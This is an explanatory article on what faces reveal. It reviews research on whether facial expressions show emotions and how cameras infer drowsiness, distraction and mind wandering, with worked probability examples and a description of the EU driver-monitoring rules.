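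Barrett's theory of constructed emotion would explain why a single emotion has such varied expressions. She treats "anger" as a category of varied episodes. Being angry with a toddler and being angry with a rival at work involve different aims, and in her theory the brain constructs each episode to suit the situation. A smile can therefore express anger as much as a scowl does, without masking a suppressed scowl.

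The psychologist Alan Fridlund proposed a third account, the behavioural ecology view, which Carlos Crivelli has developed with him. They see facial movements as tools for influencing other people. Someone who scowls is warning others to back off, and may or may not feel angry. Barrett and colleagues describe two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. Only 8 of 55 winners in the first study and 25 of 119 in the second produced a smile with raised cheeks (AU6 and AU12), which many researchers regard as the sign of real happiness. Interaction with the audience predicted these smiles better than the winners' reported happiness did. Supporters of the view say that people who make faces when alone are imagining an audience, a claim that is hard to test.

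Appraisal theories offer another explanation for why the same movement occurs in different emotions. *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) describes the idea that each part of an expression results from a particular judgement about the situation. Lowered brows, for example, might go with the judgement that something is in the way, which people make when they are angry but also when they are struggling with a difficult task.

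### Four tests for a facial sign

Consumers of this research mostly want to know whether they can infer an emotion from a face, whichever theory is right. Barrett and colleagues set four conditions for such an inference:

- Reliability: people who have the emotion make the facial movement more often than chance would predict.
- Specificity: people rarely make the movement when they do not have the emotion.
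- Generalisability: both results hold in other studies, including studies outside the laboratory and in different cultures.
- Validity: the people in the studies really have the emotion.

For reliability and specificity, the review counts rates of 70% to 90% as strong evidence, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak. It also counts a correlation between about 0.20 and 0.39 as weak. The thresholds come from earlier work by Jonathan Haidt and Dacher Keltner on how consistently people label faces. The review itself extends them to how often people make a particular expression, so a supporter of basic emotion theory could accept the figures and still reject the grade "weak".

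Validity is the hardest condition to meet. In a 1983 study, researchers gave seven-month-old babies a biscuit, took it away and saw them scowl. The researchers interpreted the scowl as anger, but the babies may have been confused or generally upset. The same group later concluded that such movements occur with distress in general.

No known pattern of heart rate, sweating or brain activity reliably identifies anger, so researchers can't use these measurements to check whether facial movements reveal it. Skin conductance, for example, can rise, fall or stay the same when people are angry. Most researchers therefore ask people what they feel. These reports can be mistaken, but they are at least independent of the face.

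### How often the predicted face appears

The review's main figures come from a meta-analysis that pooled 76 studies with 4,487 participants. Averaged over anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, people made the predicted face in 22% of emotional episodes. The proportion ranged from 11% to 35%, depending on the emotion. Where studies measured the strength of both the feeling and the expression, the average correlation between the two was 0.31, with a range from 0.06 to 0.45.

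Anger seems to be near the top of the range. According to Pocket's *Facial expressions do not reveal emotions*, people in urban cultures scowl, at least partially, in about 35% of angry episodes. A program that looks for scowls would therefore miss nearly two thirds of these episodes.

In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions*, an update of their earlier analysis, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) distinguish complete expressions from partial ones. In studies that used FACS to look for the complete expression, the emotion and its predicted expression occurred together in an average proportion of 0.13, or about one emotional episode in eight. Including partial expressions and studies that used other coding systems raised the average to 0.23. The average correlation between the strength of the feeling and the strength of the expression was 0.30. Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded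 that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted facial expressions.

How strictly a researcher defines an expression therefore matters a good deal. Accepting lowered brows alone as a sign of anger, instead of requiring the full prototype, would increase reliability by catching more angry moments, but reduce specificity by also catching more moments without anger.

Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same results. They point out that the association is up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the meta-analytic effects reported in social and personality psychology. They also object to some of the exclusions, arguing that the association would have been stronger if Durán and Fernández-Dols had included studies that compared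 the same person at different times and had counted studies of amusement in their main analysis of happiness.

Comparisons between people can hide a link between facial movements and felt emotion that exists within each person, because some people have expressive faces and others hardly move theirs. A program that follows one user for months could in principle use such a link.

Researchers can find a correlation of 0.30 important because it describes a pattern across many people, but it is modest for a single judgement. If feelings and expressions both follow a bell curve, then in a randomly chosen pair of people, the one who feels the emotion more strongly will show the stronger expression about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Comparing the correlation with other effects in psychology therefore doesn't settle whether a face can reveal an emotion.

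### Films that people felt but did not show

A recent experiment in South Korea shows how much the link between facial expression and feeling varies between emotions. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions*, showed 148 adults short clips chosen to make them joyful, anxious or sad, along with neutral ones. The participants watched alone in front of a webcam and then rated their feelings from 0 to 9. Commercial software from iMotions scored their faces from 0 to 100. The researchers measured positive expression by the software's joy score, and negative expression by the highest of its scores for sadness, fear and disgust. The table gives medians, with the facial scores converted back from the researchers' logarithmic scale.

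| Clips | Rating of the intended emotion (0–9) | Facial expression of the expected kind (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Joyful | 6.9 (joy) | 22 (positive) |
| Anxious | 7.0 (fear or anxiety) | 1.7 (negative) |
| Sad | 7.3 (sadness) | 0.5 (negative) |
| Neutral | none intended | 0.5 (negative) |

People reported the strongest feelings after the sad clips, but their facial expression scores were about the same as during the neutral clips. Felt joy was associated with stronger positive expressions in both sexes, while felt sadness had a weak or absent association with expression. Women smiled more than men at the joyful clips even though both reported similar joy, so the same score can correspond to different feelings in different people.

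The software may exaggerate the contrast. It agreed with a human rater almost perfectly on joy but only moderately on negative expressions, and averaging over whole clips gives little weight to a frown that lasts a second. Choi and colleagues also excluded seven people whose scores were implausibly high. The program had scored some faces as sad because of eyebrow shape or make-up, and others as fearful because of naturally large eyes.

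### What a scowl implies about anger

Bayes' rule can turn such rates into the probability of anger given a scowl, as it did for the woman's calls. Suppose that people scowl in 25% of angry moments and 5% of other moments, and that they are angry in 10% of all moments. Of 1,000 moments, 100 are then angry and 25 of those include a scowl. The other 900 include 45 scowls. So 25 of the 70 scowls come from anger:

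p(anger | scowl) = 25 ÷ 70 = 36%

The 25% is a rough figure based on the meta-analyses, between their average of 22% for six emotions and the 35% reported for anger. The other two inputs are invented, because how often people are angry in a given setting has to be studied, and Barrett and colleagues note that most studies don't report how often people make a face without having the emotion. The table shows how much the answer depends on these numbers.

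| Scowls when angry | Scowls when not angry | Moments that are angry | Angry, given a scowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5% | 10% | 36% |
| 25% | 5% | 2% | 9% |
| 25% | 5% | 30% | 68% |
| 25% | 1% | 10% | 74% |
| 25% | 15% | 10% | 16% |
| 70% | 5% | 10% | 61% |

A scowl is informative in every row because it raises the probability of anger. In the first row, it multiplies the odds of anger by five (25% ÷ 5%), from 1:9 to 5:9.

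Reducing the rate of scowling in other moments from 5% to 1% makes scowls a better sign of anger than raising the rate in angry moments from 25% to 70%. The last row also shows that scowling could meet the threshold for strong reliability even though nearly four in ten scowls occur without anger. In the first row, 95% of the moments without anger are also free of scowls, which would count as strong evidence of specificity, yet most scowls still have another cause.

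The absence of a scowl is only weak evidence that a person isn't angry. With the inputs in the first row, it lowers the probability of anger only from 10% to 8%. An employer who used such a program to show that staff were content would learn almost nothing from the fact that they weren't scowling.

These figures assume perfect detection of scowls. If a program instead found 80% of scowls and wrongly reported a scowl in 10% of moments without one, it would report scowls in 27.5% of angry moments and 13.5% of other moments. The chance that a reported scowl meant anger would then drop from 36% to 18%.

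### Posed and spontaneous expressions

Experiments with posed faces have done much to support the belief that faces closely match emotions. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, argue that researchers have often confused three questions: how people's faces move when they feel an emotion, how accurately observers judge what someone feels, and what emotion observers see in a face, whatever the person feels. Posed photographs can answer only the third, because the person posing may not feel any emotion.

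Two thirds of the studies of face perception in psychology and neuroscience between 2000 and 2020 took their pictures from four sources, and nearly all of those pictures were posed. For some pictures, the photographers didn't mention an emotion. To produce disgust, they told people to wrinkle the nose, part the lips and pull down the lower lip. None of the four sources has sad faces with lowered eyes, although observers take a downward gaze as a sign of sadness. According to Dawel and colleagues, observers do not see many of these expressions as genuine.

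The body also produces spontaneous and deliberate expressions differently. After certain kinds of brain damage, some people can smile on request but don't smile spontaneously at something pleasant, while others smile spontaneously but can't do so on request. Most people combine the two kinds of expression, so the smile someone gives a customer may be partly spontaneous and partly deliberate.

Posed faces fit the predictions of basic emotion theory better than spontaneous ones do. Barrett and colleagues compared the meta-analysis with two studies in which students posed emotions, one in Canada and Gabon and the other in China, India, Japan, Korea and the United States. The students worked from only a word or a short prompt, such as having been insulted and being very angry about it. Their poses gave moderate to strong support to the predicted faces for anger, fear and surprise, but the students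 may simply have known what an angry face is supposed to look like.

Even posed faces are less uniform when actors work from detailed scenarios. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, Le Mau and colleagues (2021) studied photographs of actors performing such scenarios. One group of volunteers rated how strongly each scenario would evoke 13 emotions, and coders scored the facial movements in the photographs. The researchers then used machine learning to test whether photographs with the same emotion shared a facial pattern. Only fear, happiness and surprise had even moderately reliable and specific patterns.

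A second group rated the emotions in the photographs with and without the scenarios, and the scenarios changed their ratings. The actors knew that people would look at the photographs and may not have felt the emotions they portrayed. The study therefore weakens the claim that people share one idea of an angry face, but it did not measure how people's faces move when they are angry.

Manokara and colleagues came closer to felt emotion by asking 163 Dutch speakers to talk about their own lives. Three days before the session, each person received a list of 22 positive emotions with definitions and noted an event for each. They then told these stories to a camera, alone in a room, and rated how strongly they had felt each emotion. Average intensity during the storytelling was clearly above the middle of the scale for 19 of the 22 emotions. The participants then watched their recordings and chose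 the few seconds in which they believed they had expressed each emotion most strongly.

FaceReader scored the chosen clips, and the analysis allowed for how common each movement was overall. Someone who smiles in every story would therefore not make smiling look like a sign of any particular emotion. The results fell into three groups:

- Five emotions, including admiration, had no specific facial action.
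- Nine had specific actions that did not include smiling, such as a turned head for interest and a raised chin for determination.
- Eight had smiling as a distinctive feature, among them elation and positive surprise.

Nine of the 22 emotions each had a distinct pattern of facial movement. Another eight shared patterns in pairs; for example, raised eyebrows went with both hope and inspiration. This is good evidence that positive emotions involve more than one kind of smile, and it fits later versions of basic emotion theory better than the original.

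The study gives less support to reading an emotion from a face. A link between interest and a turned head means that people turned their heads more often than expected in stories about interest, but most interested people may still have faced the camera. The participants picked their own clips and may have chosen moments when they looked the way they thought they should. All the speakers were Dutch and aged 18 to 34, and the human check left only ten facial actions in the analysis.

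### Reading faces in different cultures

If facial signals evolved before people spread around the world, people everywhere should make and read them in similar ways. Most of the evidence is about how people read them. Barrett and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 87 experiments with more than 22,000 participants, nearly all of whom chose from a short list of emotion words. Participants picked the expected word for 72% to 93% of faces from their own culture, depending on the emotion, and for 58% to 88% of faces from other cultures.

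A short list of emotion words makes it easier to match a face to the expected emotion. Someone who sees a scowl and has to choose between "happy", "sad" and "angry" can find the expected answer by elimination, and cannot answer "puzzled". In a study where speakers of several languages supplied their own words, only 25% to 49% of responses to the faces closest to the six prototypes named the expected emotion or a synonym. Participants described the fearful face as surprised 19% of the time.

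Small-scale societies provide a stronger test because people who have seen few foreign films or photographs are less likely to have learned Western conventions. Ekman's fieldwork with the Fore of Papua New Guinea in the 1960s became the best-known evidence for universal expressions. He asked people to show how their faces would look in particular situations, and 34 American students judged videos of nine of them. Choosing from six emotions, the students recognised happiness in 73% of cases, sadness in 68%, anger in 51% and disgust in 46%. They recognised surprise in 27% and fear in 18%, about what guessing would produce.

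The Fore and other groups also matched photographs to words or stories much as Western participants did. However, one of Ekman's colleagues later wrote that when people gave an answer such as "she is just looking", the researchers asked them for an emotion word instead. This would have hidden any tendency to read faces as showing actions rather than feelings.

Newer fieldwork has produced more mixed results. In 2008, researchers found that 39 Dioula speakers in Burkina Faso chose the expected words more often than chance, though agreement ranged from strong for happiness to weak for anger and fear. Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania matched stories to faces better than chance only when they could do so by telling a pleasant face from an unpleasant one. When another group of 43 Hadza described faces in their own words, they called 65% of the scowls angry but often used the same word for frowning,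 gasping and nose-wrinkling faces.

Crivelli found that Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea generally took a wide-eyed, gasping face as a threat, whereas Ekman's theory treats it as the face of fear. Display rules cannot easily explain the difference, because they govern what people show, and the islanders were interpreting a photograph of someone else. The finding fits the behavioural ecology view, in which a face signals what a person may do next, but it also fits the constructed view that cultures give facial movements different meanings.

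All these studies used posed faces or faces that researchers had selected, so they can't show how people in these societies move their faces when they are angry or afraid. In 2019, Barrett and colleagues found no study that had systematically measured spontaneous facial movements during emotions in a small-scale society.

### Making faces in different cultures

Internet videos let researchers study spontaneous faces on a much larger scale. Alan Cowen and colleagues used neural networks to look for 16 kinds of facial expression in 6 million videos from 144 countries, and to identify the context, such as a wedding or a sports competition. Each kind of expression was more common in certain contexts, and these associations were 70% preserved across 12 regions of the world (abstract reproduced in Bownds, 2020, *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*).

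One objection is that the network learned from faces rated by English speakers in India. When it labels a face in a Brazilian video "triumph", it means that these raters would call the face triumphant, but Brazilians might call it something else. Supporters can reply that the raters alone couldn't create the pattern, because if the faces at Brazilian and Japanese sports matches had nothing in common, there would be no reason for the network to give them the same label.

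The reply is a good defence of the claim that people make similar faces in similar situations, but it doesn't show what the people in the videos felt. Someone at a wedding may smile because they are happy, because they are being polite or because a relative is filming, and the smile is consistent with all three main theories.

Gallant and colleagues reviewed 21 studies, published between 1972 and 2024, of how people from different cultures produce facial expressions. They concluded that people produce expressions in largely the same way across cultures, with cultural variations that differ between posed and spontaneous expressions. One of the studies found that 84 judo competitors at the 2004 Athens Olympics made similar expressions across cultures after winning or losing.

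In another study of 163 three-year-old girls, European American girls smiled more than Chinese American girls and Chinese girls in China. Girls adopted from China by American families made more disgusted faces than girls growing up in China. Since both of these groups were born in China, the difference probably comes from upbringing.

Expressions can be "largely universal" in the sense that people across cultures make similar faces, without each face matching a particular emotion. In a study of 72 American, Japanese and Chinese 11-month-olds, researchers restrained the babies' arms to provoke anger and showed them a growling toy gorilla to provoke fear. The review lists the study as finding no cultural difference, but the study also found no clear relationship between the emotions and particular faces. In all three cultures, the babies' faces did not distinguish fear from anger. Similarity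 between cultures is therefore weak evidence that a given face reveals a given emotion.

Some of the studies were also too small to rule out a difference. According to the review, researchers often use nationality as a substitute for culture, which groups together people with very different customs.

### Where the two sides agree and disagree

The two sides of the argument over the meta-analysis are closer than they can seem. Dawel and colleagues cite both Barrett's review and the comment by Witkower, Rule and Tracy when they describe the link between facial movements and felt emotion as better than chance but weak and variable. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, Tracy and her co-authors regard facial expressions as meaningful even without a one-to-one match to six emotions, and want researchers to study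 the voice, head and body as well.

Both sides also accept that the link is stronger for some emotions than for others, though the ranking depends on the method. Durán and Fernández-Dols found it strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise, while the Korean participants showed joy most clearly. Neither side's evidence would justify judging one person's emotion from one face. The comment defends an average association across many people, and the later versions of basic emotion theory involve signals that a picture of a face doesn't capture.

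Researchers still disagree about why facial movements correspond so loosely to felt emotion. If people hide their emotions to follow social norms, known as display rules, their faces should match their feelings better when they are alone. The Korean participants were alone and had been told to experience the emotions naturally, yet their sadness barely showed. This counts against display rules as the whole explanation, although the participants knew that a webcam was recording them.

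The two sides also disagree about what recording more than the face would show. Supporters of basic emotion theory expect face, voice, posture and timing together to form a recognisable pattern in most episodes of anger. Barrett expects these combinations to vary with the situation, as the face does, so a system would still need to know what the person was trying to do. A good test would follow the same people through many ordinary days and ask them repeatedly what they felt. It would also have to count the times they scowled without being angry, which most studies have not done.

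## Inferring attention from eyes, eyelids and head

Cameras in cars and classrooms are often used to check whether someone is awake, looking at the right thing, or thinking about the task, rather than to read emotion. Programs use much the same signals for all three: the eyelids, gaze direction and head position. Sleepiness is the easiest to detect because it makes the eyelids droop, while mind-wandering may produce no visible signs.

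### The eye aspect ratio

A program can tell whether an eye is open by comparing its height with its width. Soukupová (2016), in *Eye Blink Detection Using Facial Landmarks*, used six landmarks per eye. Points p₁ and p₄ are the corners, p₂ and p₃ lie on the upper lid, and p₆ and p₅ lie below them on the lower lid. The eye aspect ratio (EAR) is

EAR = (|p₂ − p₆| + |p₃ − p₅|) ÷ (2 |p₁ − p₄|)

Suppose one eye of the woman on the video call is 30 pixels wide and her lids are 9 pixels apart at both places. Her EAR is (9 + 9) ÷ (2 × 30) = 0.30. When she blinks, the gap shrinks to 3 pixels and the EAR falls to 0.10. Leaning towards the camera enlarges the eye's height and width equally, so the EAR stays the same. Turning her head by 30 degrees reduces the eye's apparent width and raises the EAR to about 0.35.

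A low EAR does not always mean a blink, because people also narrow their eyes when they smile or yawn. No single threshold suits everyone either. The best thresholds on Soukupová's three video collections were 0.27, 0.15 and 0.08. *Eye aspect ratio for real-time drowsiness detection to improve driver safety* (2022) settled on 0.18.

Soukupová therefore tried two methods that track the ratio over time. The first is a classifier that takes 13 successive values as input. At 30 frames per second, these span about 0.43 seconds, long enough to contain a typical blink of 0.1 to 0.4 seconds. The second is a hidden Markov model, which estimates whether the eye is open or closed. Every second it re-estimates what each state looks like for that person, and it counts closures of 0.06 to 0.7 seconds as blinks. The table gives results for eight webcam videos of four people who smiled, yawned, drank and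 looked down.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 78% | 78% |
| Classifier with 13 values | 94% | 96% |
| Hidden Markov model | 92% | 86% |

The classifier finds more blinks than the hidden Markov model, but it cannot measure how long the eyes stay closed, which is the most important measure for detecting drowsiness. The hidden Markov model can measure this, although its average blink duration was 281 milliseconds, compared with 339 milliseconds in the human annotations. Both methods worked well down to about 10 frames per second.

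### PERCLOS over one minute

The best-known measure of drowsiness is PERCLOS, the percentage of time that the eyes are at least 80% closed, usually measured over one minute. Researchers introduced it in 1994 after a driving-simulator study. It is meant to capture slow eyelid droops rather than ordinary blinks.

One minute of video at 30 frames per second has 1,800 frames. Suppose a driver's EAR is 0.30 with his eyes open and 0.10 with them closed. His eyes are 80% closed at

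0.30 − 0.8 × (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.14

The program counts the frames in which his EAR is 0.14 or lower.

| What happens in the minute | Frames at or below 0.14 |
|---|---|
| 15 blinks, with 5 such frames each | 75 |
| A slow closure of 1 second | 30 |
| A slow closure of 1.5 seconds | 45 |
| A slow closure of 2 seconds | 60 |
| Total | 210 |

His PERCLOS is 210 ÷ 1,800 = 11.7%. Without the blinks, it is 135 ÷ 1,800 = 7.5%.

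Studies differ in how they measure PERCLOS, the percentage of time the eyes are closed. Abe (2023), in *PERCLOS-based technologies for detecting drowsiness*, found that some include blinks, while others leave out closures shorter than 250, 400 or 500 milliseconds. Some count an eye as closed when it is 70% or 75% shut, or whenever the software cannot find the pupil. A warning threshold from one study may therefore be wrong for another device.

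*Moderate-to-Severe OSA and Objective Drowsiness Are Associated with Driving-Related Accidents* treats a driver as drowsy if PERCLOS reaches 30% or if a single closure lasts two seconds. The PERCLOS of the driver in the example is far below 30%, but he counts as drowsy because his longest closure lasts two seconds. At 100 km/h, his car would travel 56 metres in that time.

Looking down can be mistaken for closing the eyes because the upper lid follows the eye. Soukupová filmed herself in 355 one-minute videos while working on her thesis, and decided against PERCLOS because her frequent glances at the keyboard could look like closed eyes. In a car, the same error could make a driver reading a text message seem sleepy.

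### Lapses, brain recordings and sleepy drivers

The main early test of PERCLOS kept 14 men awake for 42 hours. Every two hours, they spent 20 minutes pressing a button whenever a light appeared, and a response slower than half a second counted as a lapse. Trained scorers judged from video how far the men's eyes were closed. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *PERCLOS*, a 1998 summary of the experiment, glare spoiled the recordings of four men. For the other ten, the correlation between PERCLOS and the number of lapses per session ranged from 0.67 to 0.97 and averaged 0.88. Correlations for the more widely tested of two blink monitors ranged from −0.48 to 0.90. PERCLOS also tracked lapses better than the men's own ratings of their sleepiness.

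These correlations are high partly because everyone became sleepier over the 42 hours, so any measure that rose with time awake would have correlated with lapses to some extent. The rival devices had the same advantage, though, and mostly did worse. The correlations were also lower when the researchers compared single minutes instead of 20-minute sessions, which matters because a driver needs a warning within a minute or so. Because people scored the eyelids, the experiment validated the measure but not any particular camera system.

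Later results are more mixed. In Abe's review, PERCLOS usually rises when people go without sleep. It also predicts lapses in response to sounds, so the lapses can't all be explained by people missing a light because their eyes are closed. But PERCLOS did not change in a simulator study of 41 people who had lost up to four hours of sleep. On a closed track, it rose in drivers aged 21 to 33 after 29 hours awake but not in drivers aged 50 to 65. The older drivers kept to their lane less well, so tired people can evidently drive badly with their eyes open. Abe concludes that no single measure is consistently best for detecting drowsiness at the wheel.

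Results also depend on the device. One study recorded 22 people with two systems at once, and only one system detected the effect of a night without sleep. The other sampled the eyes three times a second, too rarely to distinguish blinks from longer closures.

Researchers have also compared PERCLOS with brain recordings in 30 patients with known or suspected sleep disorders. PERCLOS identified sleep better than the other eye measures did, but it tended to place the start of sleep too early. Its error also varied so much that the researchers advised against using it alone in clinics.

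Other comparisons with brain activity are less informative because they treated PERCLOS itself as the correct answer. *Improved drowsiness detection in drivers through optimum pairing of EEG features* lists one such detector, which used scalp electrodes and reached 92% accuracy. That accuracy measures how often the detector agreed with PERCLOS, not whether either would predict a lapse.

### What the EU requires for drowsiness

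Many drowsiness warnings in cars don't use the driver's face. According to *In-Cabin Sensing Systeme* (2022), a report by the German motoring club ADAC, they usually infer tiredness from steering, speed and driving time, and the simplest are only timers.

EU law allows this indirect approach. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) requires systems to look for signs of drowsiness in how the car moves or the driver steers, and lets manufacturers add other measures. The system must warn the driver at level 8 of the nine-level Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, "sleepy, some effort to keep awake". FIA's *ADAC investigates sensors that could prevent crashes caused by fatigue or distraction* notes that the requirement has covered new models since July 2022 and all new vehicles since July 2024.

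To get approval, a manufacturer must test the system on at least ten people who rate their own sleepiness about every five minutes. One way to pass is an average sensitivity above 40%, or 35% on an open road, so a system can miss nearly six in ten drowsy episodes and still pass. The Commission set a low threshold because it considered the technology immature. The threshold does not account for false alarms, although a general clause requires manufacturers to keep errors to a minimum.

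### Timing glances away from the road

Distraction warnings depend on where the driver is looking. The system estimates head pose and gaze, usually with an infrared camera, and works out which part of the car the line of sight meets. It then times how long the gaze stays there.

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) define the zones relative to the driver's eyes. The zone that triggers a warning is the area more than 30 degrees below eye level, which includes the driver's lap and the footwell. It excludes the windscreen and windows plus a 10-degree margin around them, the roof, and anything more than 55 degrees to either side. Manufacturers can cover a larger area.

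| Speed | Longest gaze into the lower zone before a warning | Distance travelled at the lowest speed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h or more | 3.5 seconds | 49 metres |
| 20 km/h or more | 6 seconds | 33 metres |

Because of the step at 50 km/h, a driver doing 49 km/h can cover 82 metres without a warning, further than a driver doing 50. The system may take another 1.5 seconds in difficult conditions that the manufacturer has declared.

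Gaze errors matter most near the edge of a zone. If a display is 33 degrees below the driver's eyes and the program estimates 26, the timer doesn't start. An error of this size is typical of a recent network on faces it wasn't trained on. Even when the program measures gaze accurately, the timer doesn't start for a phone held up in front of the windscreen, because the phone is outside the lower zone.

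The rule covers only long, unbroken glances. It does not require a warning for a driver who reads a message in several two-second glances, looking up for a second after each. According to the *Commission Delegated Regulation* of 13 July 2023, the European Commission intends to adopt requirements by July 2027 that address repeated short glances and cognitive distraction, in which the driver is thinking about something other than driving.

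The requirement has applied to new vehicle types since 7 July 2024 and to all new cars and vans since 7 July 2026 (European Commission, *Safer cars, safer roads*, 2026). In March 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted a proposal based on the same rule (listed by GlobalAutoRegs).

### Missed and false warnings

In the EU approval test, at least one driver stares at a series of points, such as a knee, the gear lever and the central display, once at low speed and once at higher speed. If no warning comes in time, the testers can repeat the point twice, and the system fails if it misses both repeats. By default, the test driver wears no glasses or hat and has no beard, so passing is weak evidence that the system works for drivers who do. The test also counts only missed warnings, so a system that beeped at drivers who were watching the road could still pass.

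False warnings can outnumber correct ones because long glances are rare. Suppose a careful driver looks into his lap for more than 3.5 seconds once every five hours. Suppose also that the system catches nine in ten of these glances and gives one false warning an hour. In 50 hours of driving, he gets 9 correct warnings and 50 false ones, so about 85% of the warnings are false. He may well switch the system off, which the rule allows him to do.

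Drivers' reports are an uncertain guide to how often this happens. *Subaru drivers’ experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system* found that most owners saw safety benefits in their camera-based system, though some reported false alerts. Some of those alerts may have been correct, because drivers misunderstood which behaviour should trigger one. Only 4% had turned the system off in their settings, mainly because it was annoying and gave too many alerts.

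To test for missed warnings, AAA (2022), the American motoring organisation, simulated texting, reading and watching videos in four cars on a real highway with driving assistance on. Some of the cars monitored the driver with a camera and others through the steering wheel. The cameras were better at keeping drivers focused on the road, but a driver determined to cheat could defeat them, according to CollisionWeek's *AAA Research Reveals Camera-Based Driver Monitoring Systems Perform Best but Not Foolproof* (2022).

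Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, now gives manufacturers a reason to reduce false warnings as well. Under its *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), staff also drive each car on the road, and Euro NCAP can withhold the driver monitoring score if the system causes serious acceptance problems.

### Rating engagement from video

When developers tell a test driver to look at his knee, they know the correct label for his gaze. They have no such label for engagement, so most engagement datasets rely on observers' ratings.

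Observers agree well on whether engagement is low or high, but less well on finer levels. In *The Faces of Engagement*, Whitehill, Serpell and colleagues (2014) had observers rate short clips of students doing a training task on a tablet. Kappa was 0.96 for telling low engagement from high, but 0.56 for choosing among four levels. The ratings correlated with the students' later test scores at 0.47, about as strongly as pre-test scores did (0.44).

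DAiSEE (Gupta, D'Cunha and colleagues, 2016) is one of the most widely used collections. It has 9,068 ten-second clips of 112 people watching videos, and crowd workers rated engagement in each clip on a four-level scale. They gave 4,477 clips the second-highest level and 4,071 the highest, which leaves 520, or 6%, for the two lower levels. A program that always chose the second-highest level would be right 49% of the time. Abedi and Khan (2021) reached 64% with a neural network that follows changes over time, but a program could reach that accuracy without correctly identifying any of the clips in the two lower levels.

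*Do I Have Your Attention* (Singh, Hoque and colleagues, 2023) introduced EngageNet, a dataset of about 31 hours of video from 127 people. Models that used gaze, head pose and action units assigned roughly two thirds of the clips to the correct one of four engagement levels. As with emotion labels, "correct" here means matching the observers' ratings. A student who has learned to look interested would get a high rating from the observers and from a program trained to reproduce their ratings.

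### Detecting mind wandering

Mind wandering is a shift of attention from the task to unrelated thoughts. Only the person whose mind is wandering can notice it, so researchers ask people to report it, either when they catch themselves or when a prompt interrupts them. These reports are imperfect because people's minds can wander without their realising it.

Bosch and D'Mello (2021), in *Automatic Detection of Mind Wandering from Video in the Lab and in the Classroom*, tested whether a program could predict such reports. They studied 152 university students reading a scientific text in the laboratory and 135 high school students learning biology from tutoring software in the classroom. To protect the high school students' privacy, the researchers extracted head pose and action units live and saved no classroom video.

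| Setting | F1 | Improvement over chance | Implied chance F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 0.48 | 25% | 0.30 |
| Classroom | 0.41 | 21% | 0.26 |

The improvement is the share of the distance from chance to a perfect score that the program covered, and the last column follows from it. If precision and recall were equal in the laboratory, the program would miss about half of the reported episodes, and about half of its alerts would be false. This could be acceptable for an automated tutor that quietly offers a summary after each alert, but a teacher who scolds pupils because of the alerts would often scold the wrong ones.

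People are no better than software at detecting zone-outs. In *Can Computers Outperform Humans in Detecting User Zone-Outs?* (2022), Bosch and D'Mello showed observers the ten seconds of video before each report. The combined judgement of nine untrained observers had an AUC of 0.59, and the program had 0.60. Combining the two raised it to 0.64. The modest scores therefore seem to reflect how little the mental state shows on the face, as well as the limits of the software.

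Accuracy also tends to fall in new settings. Bühler and colleagues (2024), in *From the Lab to the Wild*, trained networks on videos of people reading in a laboratory and reached an F1 of up to 0.46 on the same kind of recording. On 15 people watching lectures outside the laboratory, the F1 was 0.35. Newer datasets such as *EduGage* and *DIPSER* also collect learners' own ratings, which should make it easier to test programs against something other than how attentive learners look.

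### Looking without attending

People can look at something and not notice it, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In a 1999 experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, about half of the people counting basketball passes in a video did not notice someone in a gorilla suit walk through the game.

People can look straight at something and fail to notice it. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules and inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of a typical nodule. Twenty of them missed it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. A system that inferred attention from gaze would have wrongly concluded that these 12 noticed the gorilla, even if its gaze estimates were perfect.

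The same thing happens when people drive. Strayer, Drews and Johnston (2003) had people drive in a simulator, some of them while talking on a hands-free phone, and later tested their memory for billboards they had passed. Drivers who had been on the phone recognised fewer billboards, even among those the eye tracker showed they had looked at. Talking or thinking hard also tends to make drivers look more at the centre of the road and less at mirrors and side streets. A system that scores attention by the share of time a driver looks ahead could therefore rate a preoccupied driver above an alert one.

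Looking away can also help people think. Glenberg, Schroeder and Robertson (1998) found that people avert their gaze more often as questions get harder, and that closing their eyes helped them remember the answers. When the woman on the video call looks at the ceiling after a difficult question, she may be giving it her full attention, but an engagement score based on gaze would fall.

### How the three inferences compare

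| Inference | What the camera measures | What researchers check it against | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness | Eyelid closure | Missed responses, brain recordings | Tired people with open eyes |
| Visual distraction | Direction and length of gaze | Where a test driver is looking | Drivers who look at the road and think of something else |
| Mind wandering | Face and head movement | The person's own report | Most episodes look like ordinary concentration |

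Of the mental states inferred from faces, drowsiness has the strongest evidence, because slow eyelid closure correlates with failures to respond, which researchers can count. The evidence is better for detecting severe sleep loss over many minutes than moderate tiredness at a given moment.

Visual distraction is the safest inference when it means only that the driver is not looking at the road. A driver whose eyes have been on his lap for four seconds has not been watching the road, so the warning doesn't depend on what he was thinking. But a driver can have his eyes on the road and still not notice a cyclist.

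In a lesson or a meeting, looking away doesn't reliably show inattention, because people can listen without looking. Mind-wandering detectors therefore also use other cues from the face, but so far they do only modestly better than chance.

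## Whose faces the systems misread

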